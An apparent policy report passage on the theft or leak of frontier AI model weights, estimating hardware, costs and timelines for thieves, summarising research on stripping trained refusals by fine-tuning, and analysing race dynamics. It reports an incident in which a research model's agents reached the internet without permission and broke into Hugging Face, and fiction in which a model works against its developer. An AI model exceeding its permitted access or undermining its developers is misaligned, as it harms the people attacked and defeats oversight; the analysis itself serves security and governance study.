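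The American codebreakers' results show how much can stay hidden. The messages they deciphered revealed 349 people in the United States with covert ties to Soviet intelligence. Haynes and Klehr report that investigators could identify fewer than half of them by name, and the codebreakers had read only a fraction of the traffic. The public record of modern hacking has similar gaps. Ladish points out that most targets in leaked NSA records don't appear in any public account of an attack.

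This makes public leaks look more common relative to secret thefts than they are. Two of the four cases here were public from the start and two were secret. If every public leak becomes known but only one in four secret thefts does, the two known thefts imply eight in total, or four for every public leak. The true detection rate is unknown, but the even split would be accurate only if that rate were close to 100%.

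Known cases may also exaggerate how useful stolen secrets are. People remember Fuchs because the Soviet Union built a bomb and Khan because his centrifuges reached three more countries. A thief who took a design and never used it would attract much less attention. Failed thefts are also missing from the record, so it can't be used to work out what share of attempts succeed. An assessor can use these precedents to judge how quickly a stolen model might be used and how long a theft might stay hidden, but should estimate the yearly chance of theft from tests of the project's own defences.

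## Working out who could run, modify and improve the stolen model

The effect of a theft or leak depends on who ends up with the weights, and on whether they can only run one copy or can also run many, change the model's behaviour and make it more capable. A rival state could run enough copies to do the work of a huge research staff, while a hobbyist might not own a computer that can load the model.

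### Running one copy

AI companies run their models on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic that neural networks need. For a model to respond at a useful speed, the accelerators have to keep all its weights in fast memory, along with intermediate results for the text it is processing. No single accelerator has enough memory for a frontier model, so the operator spreads the weights over several, usually in servers that hold eight each.

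The hypothetical model's 3 trillion parameters take up 3 terabytes at 8 bits each, or 1.5 terabytes at 4 bits. The table shows how many accelerators, counted in whole servers, would hold the weights with some room for working memory. The B300 is the newest of the three chips, and the H100 dates from 2022.

| Accelerator | Memory per chip | Chips needed at 8 bits | Chips needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
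| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 16 | 8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB | 24 | 16 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 48 | 24 |

Rental prices vary by supplier and contract length. All hardware costs in this section assume a price of $6 an hour for each B300. At that price, the 8-bit version costs $96 an hour to run, or about $69,000 a month, and the 4-bit version costs half as much.

Kimi K3 is a good check on these numbers because its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, close to the size of the hypothetical model at 4 bits. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the vLLM project, which makes a widely used free program for running language models, gives a minimum of eight B300s or 16 B200s, the same as in the table. The project adds that the model barely fits on a single B300 server. A commenter on *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, said it would take about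 21 H100s, which rounds up to three full servers.

Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), Daniel Commey cites this figure to argue that a "downloadable" model is far from "usable" for anyone without such equipment. But Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026) describes 64 as the recommendation for production, where the model must serve many customers reliably. A thief with a single task in mind could use the minimum hardware needed to run the model.

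Memory sets the minimum hardware needed to run K3, because the model does little arithmetic for its size. It uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, but all 2.8 trillion have to be in memory because the next token may need a different selection. On eight chips of the B300's generation, vLLM produced 331 tokens per second for a single user, or roughly 250 words. At $48 an hour for the eight chips, that is about $40 per million tokens, compared with the $15 that Moonshot AI charges. A commercial host can charge less because it serves many customers on the same chips.

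A project with a government's budget might build a larger model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the blogger scaling01 mentions a rumour that Claude Mythos Preview has 10 trillion parameters, and says several American companies are working on models of that size. Running a 10-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits would take 40 B300s and cost about $173,000 a month.

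A state or a large company could afford all of this. So could a criminal syndicate, which on RAND's scale can spend up to $1 million on an operation. That would pay for more than a year of running the 3-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits. The syndicate would have to find someone willing to rent it the chips, but companies that rent out bare servers often don't know what their customers run on them.

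Individuals are the hardest group to classify. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out chips, says that running K3 at home on consumer hardware isn't feasible. The commenter on Hugging Face suggested linking 16 DGX Sparks, small desktop machines with 128 gigabytes of memory each. Nvidia charged $3,999 for each machine at launch in 2025, so 16 would cost about $64,000 at that price. A wealthy enthusiast could afford them, but most people couldn't. The linked machines could hold the hypothetical model at 4 bits, though they would run it slowly.

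Most people who use K3 don't run the weights themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 11 companies that run the model for paying customers, including Amazon and Databricks. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that K3's successor costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Large companies would refuse to host a model they knew to be stolen. But if the stolen weights were released publicly, one host in a country that tolerated it would be enough to give individuals access for a few dollars. If the theft stayed secret, individuals would get access only if the thief sold it.

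The thief also needs software that applies the weights correctly. K3's design is unusual, and vLLM's programmers had to adapt their program to each new feature. They had it ready on the day Moonshot AI released the weights, but Moonshot AI had shared the design with them beforehand, and engineers from Nvidia and AMD had helped.

Someone who stole a project's weights would get no such help. If they also stole the project's own software, which is tiny compared with the weights, they could have the model running within days. Otherwise they would have to reconstruct the model's design from the names and dimensions of the stored weights, which might take skilled engineers several weeks.

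Such a delay is shorter than the three months used in the comparison with past thefts. If every thief lost one month, stealing a model with a four-month lead would still gain the thief three months, and stealing one with a 24-month lead would gain 23. The single project would then break even at a yearly risk of about 5%, instead of 7% with no delay.

### Running many copies

Once a thief can run one copy, the number of further copies depends only on how many chips they have.

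One installation can also work on many tasks at once, but each user then waits longer. With 16 chips set up to serve one user as fast as possible, vLLM reached 370 tokens per second. A larger installation set up for volume handled more than 2,000 tokens per second on each chip, though that figure probably includes text the model reads as well as text it writes.

To estimate how many AI agents each chip could support, this report halves the 2,000 tokens per second because the hypothetical model uses 8 bits per weight instead of K3's 4, then halves it again to allow for chips that are idle, broken or poorly used. That leaves 500 tokens per second for each chip. If an agent reads and writes an average of 50 tokens per second, one chip can support ten agents.

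Market prices suggest that this estimate isn't too optimistic. At $6 an hour, a chip that handles 500 tokens per second costs $3.33 per million tokens. DeepInfra's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the company's average price for K3 as about $2.19 per million tokens, for a typical mix of input and output. That price has to cover more than the chips.

| B300-class chips available | Copies at top speed (16 chips each) | Agents at ordinary speed |
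|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | Up to 160 |
| 1,000 | 62 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 6,250 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 62,500 | 10 million |

A criminal group might rent the chips in the first row, and a well-funded start-up those in the second. The largest companies are closer to the last row. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in January 2025 that the company would have more than 1.3 million AI chips by the end of that year, though many of them were slower than a B300. China's stock is harder to establish because it includes imported, smuggled and domestically made chips of very different quality.

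Moonshot AI had the weights of its own model, Kimi K3, but had to pause new subscriptions soon after the launch because it lacked computing power, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. A state that stole a better model would face the same shortage of chips if it wanted to offer the model to its whole economy.

Export controls affect how severe that shortage would be for China. Commey reports that in January 2026 the United States began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of normally refusing them. The H200 is older and slower than the B300. Chinese users can also turn to Huawei's Ascend chips. The instructions on vLLM's *Kimi K3* page link to a version of the model for those chips and a tutorial for running it. Adapting a stolen model to Huawei's chips would take extra work, but Chinese engineers have already done this for a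 model of almost the same size.

A consolidated project might control far more chips than anyone else, especially if chipmakers sold to it first, as Belfield proposes. Suppose American developers have 2 million B300-class chips in total, while a rival state has 400,000 chips that are each a quarter as fast. The rival could use a stolen model to run about a million agents. That would be a quarter as many as the model's developer could run if it were one of five equal American companies, and a twentieth as many if it were a single project with all 2 million chips.

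Concentrating the chips therefore protects the project's lead in anything that depends on the amount of work done, such as AI research or scientific discovery, but it does much less to protect third parties. The rival has a million agents in both cases and could use them to attack a power company that has none. The number of copies the project can run also makes no difference to a lone criminal who needs one good answer.

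The arrangement also affects which large companies would gain from a leak. In a dispersed industry, Google would learn little by running OpenAI's model, because it has one of similar ability. If a project had shut Google out of frontier development, Google would still have the data centres and engineers to exploit a leaked model within days. Legal penalties would probably deter American companies from using it, but they wouldn't apply to every company abroad. If the government had taken over the companies' chips for the project, few large companies would be able to exploit the model.

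More agents also mean more attempts at any one task. Commey cites AISI's estimates that having a model spend 100 million tokens attacking a simulated company network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On the assumptions above, the same attempt with the stolen model would cost $333. A group with $1 million could afford 3,000 attempts, though these prices exclude the operators' time and the work of finding targets.

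### Removing the safeguards

A thief can run the stolen model without the filters that screen questions and answers, because those filters are separate programs. The developer also can't monitor how the thief uses the model or cut off access for misuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists these among the main reasons why open-weight models are hard to manage. The remaining safeguards are the behaviours the developer trained into the weights, chiefly refusing dangerous requests.

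A model's habit of refusing harmful requests is easy to remove. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of modification to 21 open-weight models, including five versions of one model that other researchers had hardened. For each pairing, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most helpful with harmful requests without lowering its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%. They graded the answers from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for specific and convincing help. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one modification.

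The 10% limit matters because a modified model may agree to everything but be too damaged to help. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, some models became more compliant but may have lost the ability to give dangerous help. A thief who ignored such a limit could lose part of the stolen lead. They could still be ahead after some damage if the lead were 24 months, but with a four-month lead even a small loss might leave them no better off than with a model they could have downloaded.

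The main tests covered models of up to 8 billion parameters, and further tests went up to 70 billion. The hypothetical model is more than 40 times the size of the largest model tested, so the results may not carry over exactly. The larger size would probably matter mainly by raising the cost. Renting 24 B300s for a week would cost about $24,000, compared with the few hundred dollars that Ladish's group spent on Llama 2. A criminal group could still afford that. It would also need someone who knew how to do the work, but far more people can do this than can train a frontier model.

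Researchers have tried to make models that resist modification. In a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, Casper and colleagues write that developers of these defences often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but outside testers have found that the best defences last for only several hundred. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make the process burdensome.

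Some attackers wouldn't need to fine-tune the stolen model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds that models hardened against fine-tuning remain vulnerable to simpler attacks that involve no training. The defences make a model less likely to use the harmful knowledge it gained in pre-training, but they don't remove that knowledge. The paper proposes a new defence that made both kinds of attack less successful, though it doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

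A more promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data before the model learns from it. Casper and colleagues report that this has considerably reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, and that in one case the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. But another team found that one form of filtering had no useful effect on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The effect seems to last best when filtering covers an entire scientific field. Filtering out hacking knowledge may be especially hard, because attacking a computer system takes largely the same knowledge as defending it.

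Moonshot AI says it cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills by removing hacking data before releasing the model (Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026)). It published the weights less than two weeks after the release (TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026)). A buyer or a government would want to know whether fine-tuning on hacking data restores those skills, since a hostile user would try this.

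A national project would probably find filtering less attractive than Moonshot AI did, because it might want its model to find software flaws or study dangerous pathogens. The project could train a filtered version for outside customers and keep the complete one in its most secure enclave. Stealing the filtered version would be much less dangerous, but a state would try to steal the complete one.

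Refusals trained into a model still have some value after it leaks. Commey's model of open releases assumes that skilled adversaries can remove the safeguards but that the safeguards still deter some casual misuse. That assumption is more reasonable in the first days after a public release than later, because once one person posts a version with the safeguards removed, nobody else needs the skill to remove them. Users have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues, and anyone can download the results.

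### Fitting part of the ability onto cheaper hardware

Compression stores the same model in less space, usually by rounding each weight to fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 8. Moonshot AI prepared K3 for 4-bit weights during fine-tuning, so it loses no accuracy in that form. A model designed for 8 bits would lose some accuracy if a thief rounded it to 4. People have compressed K3 further, but Thunder Compute says that these versions still need several data-centre chips. With compression alone, a small company could therefore run a frontier model, but someone with a gaming computer could not. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 50 billion parameters at 4 bits, or a sixtieth of the hypothetical model.

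To get a model that small, someone has to distil the large one. DeepSeek did this itself, releasing six distilled models alongside R1 in January 2025. scaling01 suspects that Claude Fable 5 was also distilled from a larger model, Mythos Preview, and estimates that the two score almost the same on Epoch AI's general index. If scaling01 is right, a developer with full access to a large model can put most of its measured ability into a smaller, cheaper one.

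Distillation is much easier for a thief who holds the weights than for an ordinary customer. The thief can see the probability the model gives to every possible next token, and a smaller model can learn more from those probabilities than from the finished text. The developer also can't close the thief's account or limit usage. At 500 tokens per second per chip, two B300 servers could generate about 690 million tokens of training material a day, or about 5 billion a week. For comparison, the American agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024.

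The smaller model would have only some of the original's abilities, doing best at the kinds of task in its training examples and worse at long or unfamiliar ones. That might be enough for a thief with one purpose, such as writing attack software. After a public release, many people could train small models for different purposes, and individuals could download the ones that worked. Models that run on consumer chips have recently matched the frontier within about a year, so the leak of a model 24 months ahead might give individuals some abilities two or three years sooner than they would otherwise have had them.

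### Making the model more capable

A thief can train a stolen model further or use it to help build a successor. Further training is much easier because it starts from the finished weights, and it is worth more than it used to be. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training, including refining a model for particular tasks. A thief could therefore extend the lead for a while without repeating initial training, the most expensive stage.

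Further training needs more hardware than running the model. The usual method adjusts every weight and stores about 16 bytes for each, including the next correction and a record of earlier ones. A model with 3 trillion parameters would need 48 terabytes, or 167 B300s before any working memory. Two hundred B300s would cost about $29,000 a day. Cheaper methods that adjust only a small number of added weights can change the model's behaviour, but may not be enough to teach it difficult new abilities.

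The training material matters at least as much. Developers teach an agent to do long tasks by having it practise in simulated workplaces they build, on huge numbers of problems whose solutions a computer can check. These problems and simulators are not in the weights, though some of the software is public. *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on Hugging Face, reports that Moonshot AI released six software packages with the model, including the system it had used to run isolated practice environments when training K3 as an agent. But when K3's weights came out, vLLM's developers still described full support for this kind of training as future work. Outsiders could run the model on the first day, but they had to wait for ready-made tools to improve it.

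Training a successor from scratch takes far more computing. A training run of 10^27 FLOP, the Forethought plan's limit for outsiders, would take 116 days on 100,000 chips if each chip performed 10^15 useful operations per second. It would take more than three years on 10,000 chips and almost 32 years on 1,000. Only a state or one of the largest companies could attempt it.

The final run is also the smaller part of the work. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs used roughly 10% to 23% of research computing at three companies. If the same shares applied to a thief with 100,000 chips, the whole effort would take between about 17 months and a little over three years, most of it spent on experiments to find out which methods work. A thief who had also stolen the project's algorithmic insights could skip many of those experiments and might need little more than the 116 days that the final run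 takes.

Cloutier and colleagues describe how competitors already reverse-engineer each other's advances. A thief with the weights can examine the model far more closely than a customer can. The thief can learn the model's size and structure from the weights, and tests may show what sort of training produced its behaviour, but the weights don't show which ideas the project tried and abandoned.

The stolen model might supply some of the missing know-how itself. Kimi K3 gives an idea of what a model from mid-2026 could contribute. SemiAnalysis lists its score as 48.3 on 30 tasks in which an agent must invent general-purpose machine-learning methods within five hours. scaling01 ranks K3 with Claude Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips, which speeds up every experiment. K3 also wrote two of the software packages that Moonshot AI published, although the company labels them demonstrations.

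These tasks are parts of a researcher's job. A model 24 months ahead could probably do most of that job, including planning experiments and interpreting their results. It might also contain knowledge that isn't in the public literature. If the project had trained it on internal code and research notes to help its staff, the weights would contain some of the project's secret methods, and the thief could ask the model for them. A project that wants to keep its insights separate from its weights should therefore avoid training its main model on those insights, or accept that one theft could expose both.

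But even an excellent AI researcher has to test ideas on chips. The rival with the equivalent of 100,000 B300s would need all of them to run a million agents, leaving none for anything else. If it gave half the chips to the agents, 500,000 agents would share the other 50,000 chips for experiments, or one chip for every ten agents. Beyond some point, additional agents would mostly wait. They could still help get more out of the chips by choosing experiments more carefully and writing more efficient code.

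The project would meanwhile run the same model on 2 million chips, with complete knowledge of how it was made. The thief would match the project's ability at first but would probably fall behind again. It would fall behind faster if AI research depends mainly on experiments than if it depends mainly on good ideas. In a dispersed industry of five companies, each with a fifth of those chips, the thief might stay close for longer.

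### How long each holder would need

The times below assume that the holder has just obtained the 8-bit version of the hypothetical model, but not the project's training methods. They are rough estimates based on the calculations above.

| Holder | Run one copy | Run many copies | Remove safeguards | Improve the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Days with the project's software, weeks without it | One to three months for up to a million agents, if it has the equivalent of 100,000 B300s and must adapt the model to several kinds of chip | Days to two weeks, because it already employs specialists | One to three months for further training; 17 to 38 months for a successor, or about four to six if it also steals the methods |
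| Large company | Days with the software, weeks without it | Two to six weeks, if it has its own data centres and accepts the legal risk | Days to two weeks, because it already employs specialists | One to three months for further training; 17 to 38 months for a successor, if it has 100,000 chips to spare |
| Small company or criminal group | One to four weeks, if it can rent 16 chips and get working software | One to three months for up to 10,000 agents, if it can pay for 1,000 chips | Two to six weeks, if it can hire a specialist and rent 24 chips | Three to six months for one narrow skill, if it can rent 200 chips; a successor is out of reach |
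| Individual | Days after a public release, if someone hosts the model; one to three months on about $64,000 of desktop machines, at 4 bits | Not feasible without someone else's chips | Days to weeks after a public release, if someone posts a modified version | Not feasible for the full model; weeks to months to adapt a small distilled one, if someone publishes it |

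## Assessing the consequences of secret theft and of public release

A secret theft gives the project's model to one more organisation, probably a state that has plenty of chips and good reasons to keep the theft secret. It mainly threatens the project's lead, and could do so for years before anyone noticed. A public release makes the model available to everyone, including people whom no government can threaten or bargain with. But defenders know about a public release from the first day, and they can use the model too.

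### How a secret theft can become a public release

A state that steals the weights has to protect its copy, and its security may be worse than the project's. An employee could leak the copy, another country could steal it, or the state could pass it to an ally with poor security. The state might also sell the model once it had a better one, much as A. Q. Khan sold surplus centrifuges.

If the project discovered the theft and began to pull ahead again, the thief could also deliberately publish the weights to destroy whatever commercial or military value the model still had for the project. The thief would lose its exclusive access, but a model that was falling behind would be worth less to it anyway.

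A leak of the stolen copy matters most while other people lack a comparable model. Suppose the thief has a 10% chance per year of losing or publishing its copy. If others need 24 months to match the model, there is a 19% chance that the copy becomes public first. If they need only four months, the chance is about 3%.

### The lead and the option to pause

A lead is useful partly because it gives the project time to be cautious. Hadshar and Davidson argue in a note for Forethought that a project far ahead of China would have time to stop at the most dangerous stage, between AI that matches people and AI that far surpasses them. A project with a small lead has more reason to race. Anyone who estimates the lead therefore has to lower the estimate to account for the chance that China steals the weights.

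The project's leaders can't make that discount accurately if they don't know about a theft. Suppose they have a 24-month lead and stop development for a year to investigate a worrying result, unaware that a rival copied the model the day before. If the rival improves the model at half the project's usual speed, the rival will be six months ahead when the project resumes, but the leaders will think they are still a year ahead.

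If the theft becomes known, both sides may start to race. Suppose the project's model can do about 90% of the work of AI research. At full speed, the project needs four months to build a much better successor and another four to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every intellectual task. The rival that stole the model has a fifth as many chips, so it should need 20 months for each step, or 40 months in total compared with the project's eight.

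But neither side knows these figures. The project's analysts think each of the rival's steps could take from 5 to 80 months. If each takes only 5 months, the rival would finish in 10, which would leave the project only two months for extra safety work. The rival knows even less about the project, and fears that each of the project's steps could take as little as a month. So both sides have a reason to hurry, even though the project is well ahead.

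Without the theft, the rival would first have had to match the model, which might have taken 12 to 24 months. It would have finished in 22 months at the earliest, at least 14 months after the project. The project could have given half its chips to safety research and still finished first. It would also have had longer to negotiate. A promise to spend half the chips on safety is worth little if the other side can't check it, and the two sides would need time to agree on how to check.

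The result depends heavily on how many chips each side has. If the rival had only a twentieth as many as the project, it would need at least 40 months after the theft to build superintelligence, and the project could still pause for more than two years. One of five equal companies would have a fifth of the project's chips, which is only four times as many as the same rival. The company would need 40 months to build superintelligence and the rival could finish just as soon, so the company would have no time to pause.

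### A theft in fiction

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows a theft like this month by month. It is fiction, written in 2025 as a forecast, so it can show how a theft might lead to a race but isn't evidence that one would. In the story, the American company OpenBrain leads the Chinese company DeepCent by about six months. Chinese intelligence thinks it may be able to steal OpenBrain's weights only once, because the company will notice and improve its security. Chinese intelligence therefore has to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one that may be harder to steal.

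In the fictional scenario "AI 2027", China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. The model has tripled the speed at which its American developer, OpenBrain, finds better algorithms. The thieves copy about 4% of the weights from each of some 25 servers and finish in under two hours. A monitoring program detects the transfer. The American president orders cyberattacks on the Chinese AI company DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because China has cut its main AI site off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

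By August, DeepCent has improved the stolen model but is advancing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has too few chips. In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the newest model is working against the company and asks to shelve it. The evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind, so the company's leaders fear that stopping alone would give China the lead.

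The gap is narrow partly because of the theft, but also because DeepCent was never far behind and had spies inside OpenBrain. By August, AI is speeding up OpenBrain's research about 25 times, so its two-month lead amounts to roughly four years of ordinary progress on algorithms. That could be enough to decide a war, but two months could still be too short for a careful investigation.

The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that real progress has run at roughly 70% to 90% of the story's pace. The group thinks the six-month lag for China was about right, but sees no sign that China has merged its AI companies as in the story. It also doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic have reached SL3, because neither is secure against current AI agents, though it acknowledges that the weights themselves may be better protected.

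A second piece of fiction, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, sets the theft in an industry of competing companies. OpenBrain is only about a month ahead of its American competitors in AI research when China steals its weights. Even without the theft, it could hardly have paused for long, because its competitors would have overtaken it. Theft from a single project therefore removes the option of a long pause, which competing companies mostly don't have anyway unless they all agree to stop or a government makes them.

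### Whether weak security makes racing less worthwhile

Arguably, an AI race would be less intense if model weights were easy to steal. If the loser could copy the winner's model within weeks, winning would bring only a brief advantage and losing would be less frightening, so both sides would have less reason to give up safety for speed.

Espionage can also correct exaggerated fears. Suppose two equally matched countries each think there is a 30% chance that the other is far ahead. Each may speed up as a precaution, notice the other doing the same, and speed up again. Examining each other's models would have reassured them that neither was far ahead.

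*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists some 400 open research questions, including whether strong security does harm in this way. The question matters a great deal in one future it describes, in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep the weights from terrorists but weak enough for governments to see what their rivals were doing.

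It would be hard to keep security at a level that lets a rival look at a model but not copy it, because an intelligence service that can get in to look can often copy the model too. Copying a model gives a country the model itself, unlike counting a rival's warheads, which only gives it information. The two sides could instead let each other use their best models under supervision, but each would have to prove that it wasn't hiding a better one.

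The argument also assumes that the weights stay easy to steal. After the first serious theft, the government would probably tighten security. The stolen model would have brought the rival almost level with the project, and neither could count on stealing the other's next model. That is close to the worst case, because both would expect the winner to keep its advantage. Companies also build most models to make money, so the risk of theft by a foreign state may not slow them down much.

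A project that plans to reach SL5 eventually therefore has little reason to accept weak security in the meantime. This argument matters less in a dispersed industry, because a four-month lead is a small advantage even if nobody steals the weights.

### Why public release may be worse than theft by a superpower

On one view, a public release may be worse than a theft by China, because the threat of retaliation doesn't restrain many of the people who get the model. States can deter a rival superpower because it has cities, an economy and a government that wants to survive, but terrorists have much less to lose and may be impossible to find. The United States and China could therefore share an interest in keeping advanced models from terrorists even while they compete, as the nuclear powers have tried to keep bombs from everyone else.

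A public release also gives China the model, and China loses only the secrecy and exclusive access that theft would have given it. For a government that worries about both China and terrorists, public release is worse than secret theft in almost every respect, though the government at least knows what has happened.

Theft by a superpower can still do harm that no terrorist could. A state running a million AI agents might automate its weapons research or find ways into an opponent's military networks. If the stolen model helped locate the opponent's missile submarines, the state could even undermine the deterrence meant to restrain it. Participants in a January 2026 discussion, reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), regarded the theft of weights as a strategic and geopolitical risk. They worried that many AI companies still had security like that of universities or start-ups.

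In their ratings of possible futures, Barnett and Scher give an American national project a low risk of misuse by malicious groups but a high risk of war, permanent authoritarian rule and humans losing control of AI. They give lightly regulated private companies a high risk of misuse and loss of control, but only a medium risk of war or authoritarian rule. The project's low rating for misuse depends on its weights staying secret. If the weights were released publicly, the project would lose its main safety advantage over the companies, while the arms race it had helped to start would continue.

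### What attackers and defenders would gain

Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. The participants in the Federation of American Scientists discussion thought that agents that can work alone only for short periods might already be enough to speed up attacks and make sophisticated ones cheaper.

An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of what a frontier model can do with reduced safeguards. An autonomous agent broke into parts of the computer systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to Commey's account of the investigations, OpenAI found that one of its own unreleased research models was mainly responsible. OpenAI had been running the model with reduced safeguards to test its hacking ability. Its agents had worked together and reached the internet without permission. A thief could run such a model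 without any safeguards all the time, and would choose the targets.

The same incident shows why defenders might want the weights. Hugging Face's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models they tried first refused to help because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, so no outside company saw the evidence.

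Defenders could use a leaked model in the same way, but they would benefit more slowly than attackers. Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack, while defenders need 20 days to write a patch and another 60 to get it installed everywhere. Some machines are then exposed for 50 days. If a better model makes both the attack and the patch ten times faster to write, the attack takes three days and the patch two. But installation still takes 60 days, so the exposure grows to 59 days. Slow installation also helped WannaCry, which spread through machines that lacked a patch Microsoft had released 59 days earlier.

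Attackers would also find more flaws. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI and passes them to government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. According to Commey, the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone repaired the flaws.

If the project had a four-month lead, the models defenders already used could also find many of the flaws that the leaked model could find. With a 24-month lead, defenders might have no comparable model, unless the project had been quietly using its own to repair software.

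The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. That doesn't show that they would, and an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. But a leak would remove the safeguards while the risk was still uncertain. Barnett and Scher doubt that better defences can solve the problem, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

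The number of people with access matters even if each is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. As an invented example, suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. If a leak gives them the model 24 months early, the chance of at least one success in that time rises from 2% to 18%. With four months of early access, it rises from 0.3% to 3%. A longer period of early access is therefore worse even when one success would be a catastrophe. A secret theft by a state gives the model to none of these groups unless the state shares it or loses it.

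### How a leak multiplies critical attempts

A critical attempt is a training run or deployment of a system so powerful that if people failed to control it, nobody could correct the failure afterwards. Several proposals try to limit such attempts. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban the training runs that lead to them. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, is a recommendation written as a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

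A government enforcing such limits has to monitor what is expensive and hard to hide, mainly large data centres and long training runs. But a leaked model has already been through its expensive training. Anyone can run the hypothetical model on 16 chips or train it further on about 200, whereas a new frontier model takes 100,000 or so. Barnett and Scher point out that if fine-tuning alone can make a model dangerous, governments have to monitor quite small amounts of computing power. Inspectors would suddenly have to watch thousands of small sites instead of a few enormous ones, and nobody could recall the file. Cheaper chips and better training methods also weaken these limits, but over years, which gives governments time to adjust.

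If each attempt independently fails with probability *f*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Critical attempts | Example | 2% chance of failure each | 10% chance of failure each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single project | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | A single project and one thief | 4% | 19% |
| 5 | Five developers | 10% | 41% |
| 6 | Five developers and one thief | 11% | 47% |
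| 10 | Ten holders after a public release | 18% | 65% |

If nothing else changes, a secret theft doubles the single project's risk but raises the five developers' risk by only about a fifth. The single project would still be safer than the five developers. But other things would probably change. If the race made both the project and the thief careless enough to raise the chance of failure per attempt from 2% to 10%, the total risk would rise from 2% to 19%, mostly because of the carelessness. The project may also make more than one attempt. At 2% per attempt, training five dangerous models in a row carries the same 10% risk as five developers training one each.

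The attempts may not be independent, because ten holders running the same weights would have the same hidden flaws in their models. If only those flaws could cause a failure, either all ten attempts would fail or none would, and the total risk would stay at 2%. In practice, some holders would remove safeguards, train the model further or give it more freedom, so their risks would be only partly correlated.

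Some holders would also be much less careful than others. If nine holders each had a 2% chance of failure and a tenth had a 30% chance, the chance of at least one failure would be 42%. A public release makes a careless holder more likely, because nobody chooses who gets the weights.

However, many holders might never make a critical attempt. If the leaked model isn't dangerous enough and only a successor would be, an attempt could take 100,000 chips and well over a year. Perhaps three states or companies would try. The total risk would be about 6% if each attempt carried a 2% risk, or about 27% if each carried a 10% risk. This protection would weaken if better methods kept halving the computing needed every eight months, since the same result would take only 12,500 chips after two years.

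If the leaked model is already dangerous enough, running it could itself be a critical attempt, even on a few chips. A shortage of chips might limit the damage, since a hostile system on 16 chips can do much less than one on 100,000, but an AI able to break into other data centres might not stay on 16. An assessor therefore has to judge whether the project's current model could cause an irreversible failure, or only a later one could. In the five-developer scenario, this question matters for a shorter time, because other developers will have a comparable model four months later even without a leak.

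### A leak as a check on the project's power

A leak would also end the project's monopoly, and that monopoly may itself be dangerous. This danger is Hadshar and Davidson's main reason for opposing consolidation in their note for Forethought. A single project has no competitor with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. It doesn't have to sell its best systems to stay in business, so the rest of the world may get much less use of them. It would also work closely with the government, which would then be less able to act as an independent check.

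In the extreme case, a small group could use the AI to take permanent control of the country. Hadshar and Davidson worry that the project's leaders could make the AI secretly loyal to them, and that few people outside the project would have the skill to detect it.

If the weights became public, outside researchers could look for such loyalties, and other companies could offer the model to customers the project had refused. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* similarly argues that open-weight models support innovation and help prevent a concentration of power. It adds that society needs strong defences against their misuse.

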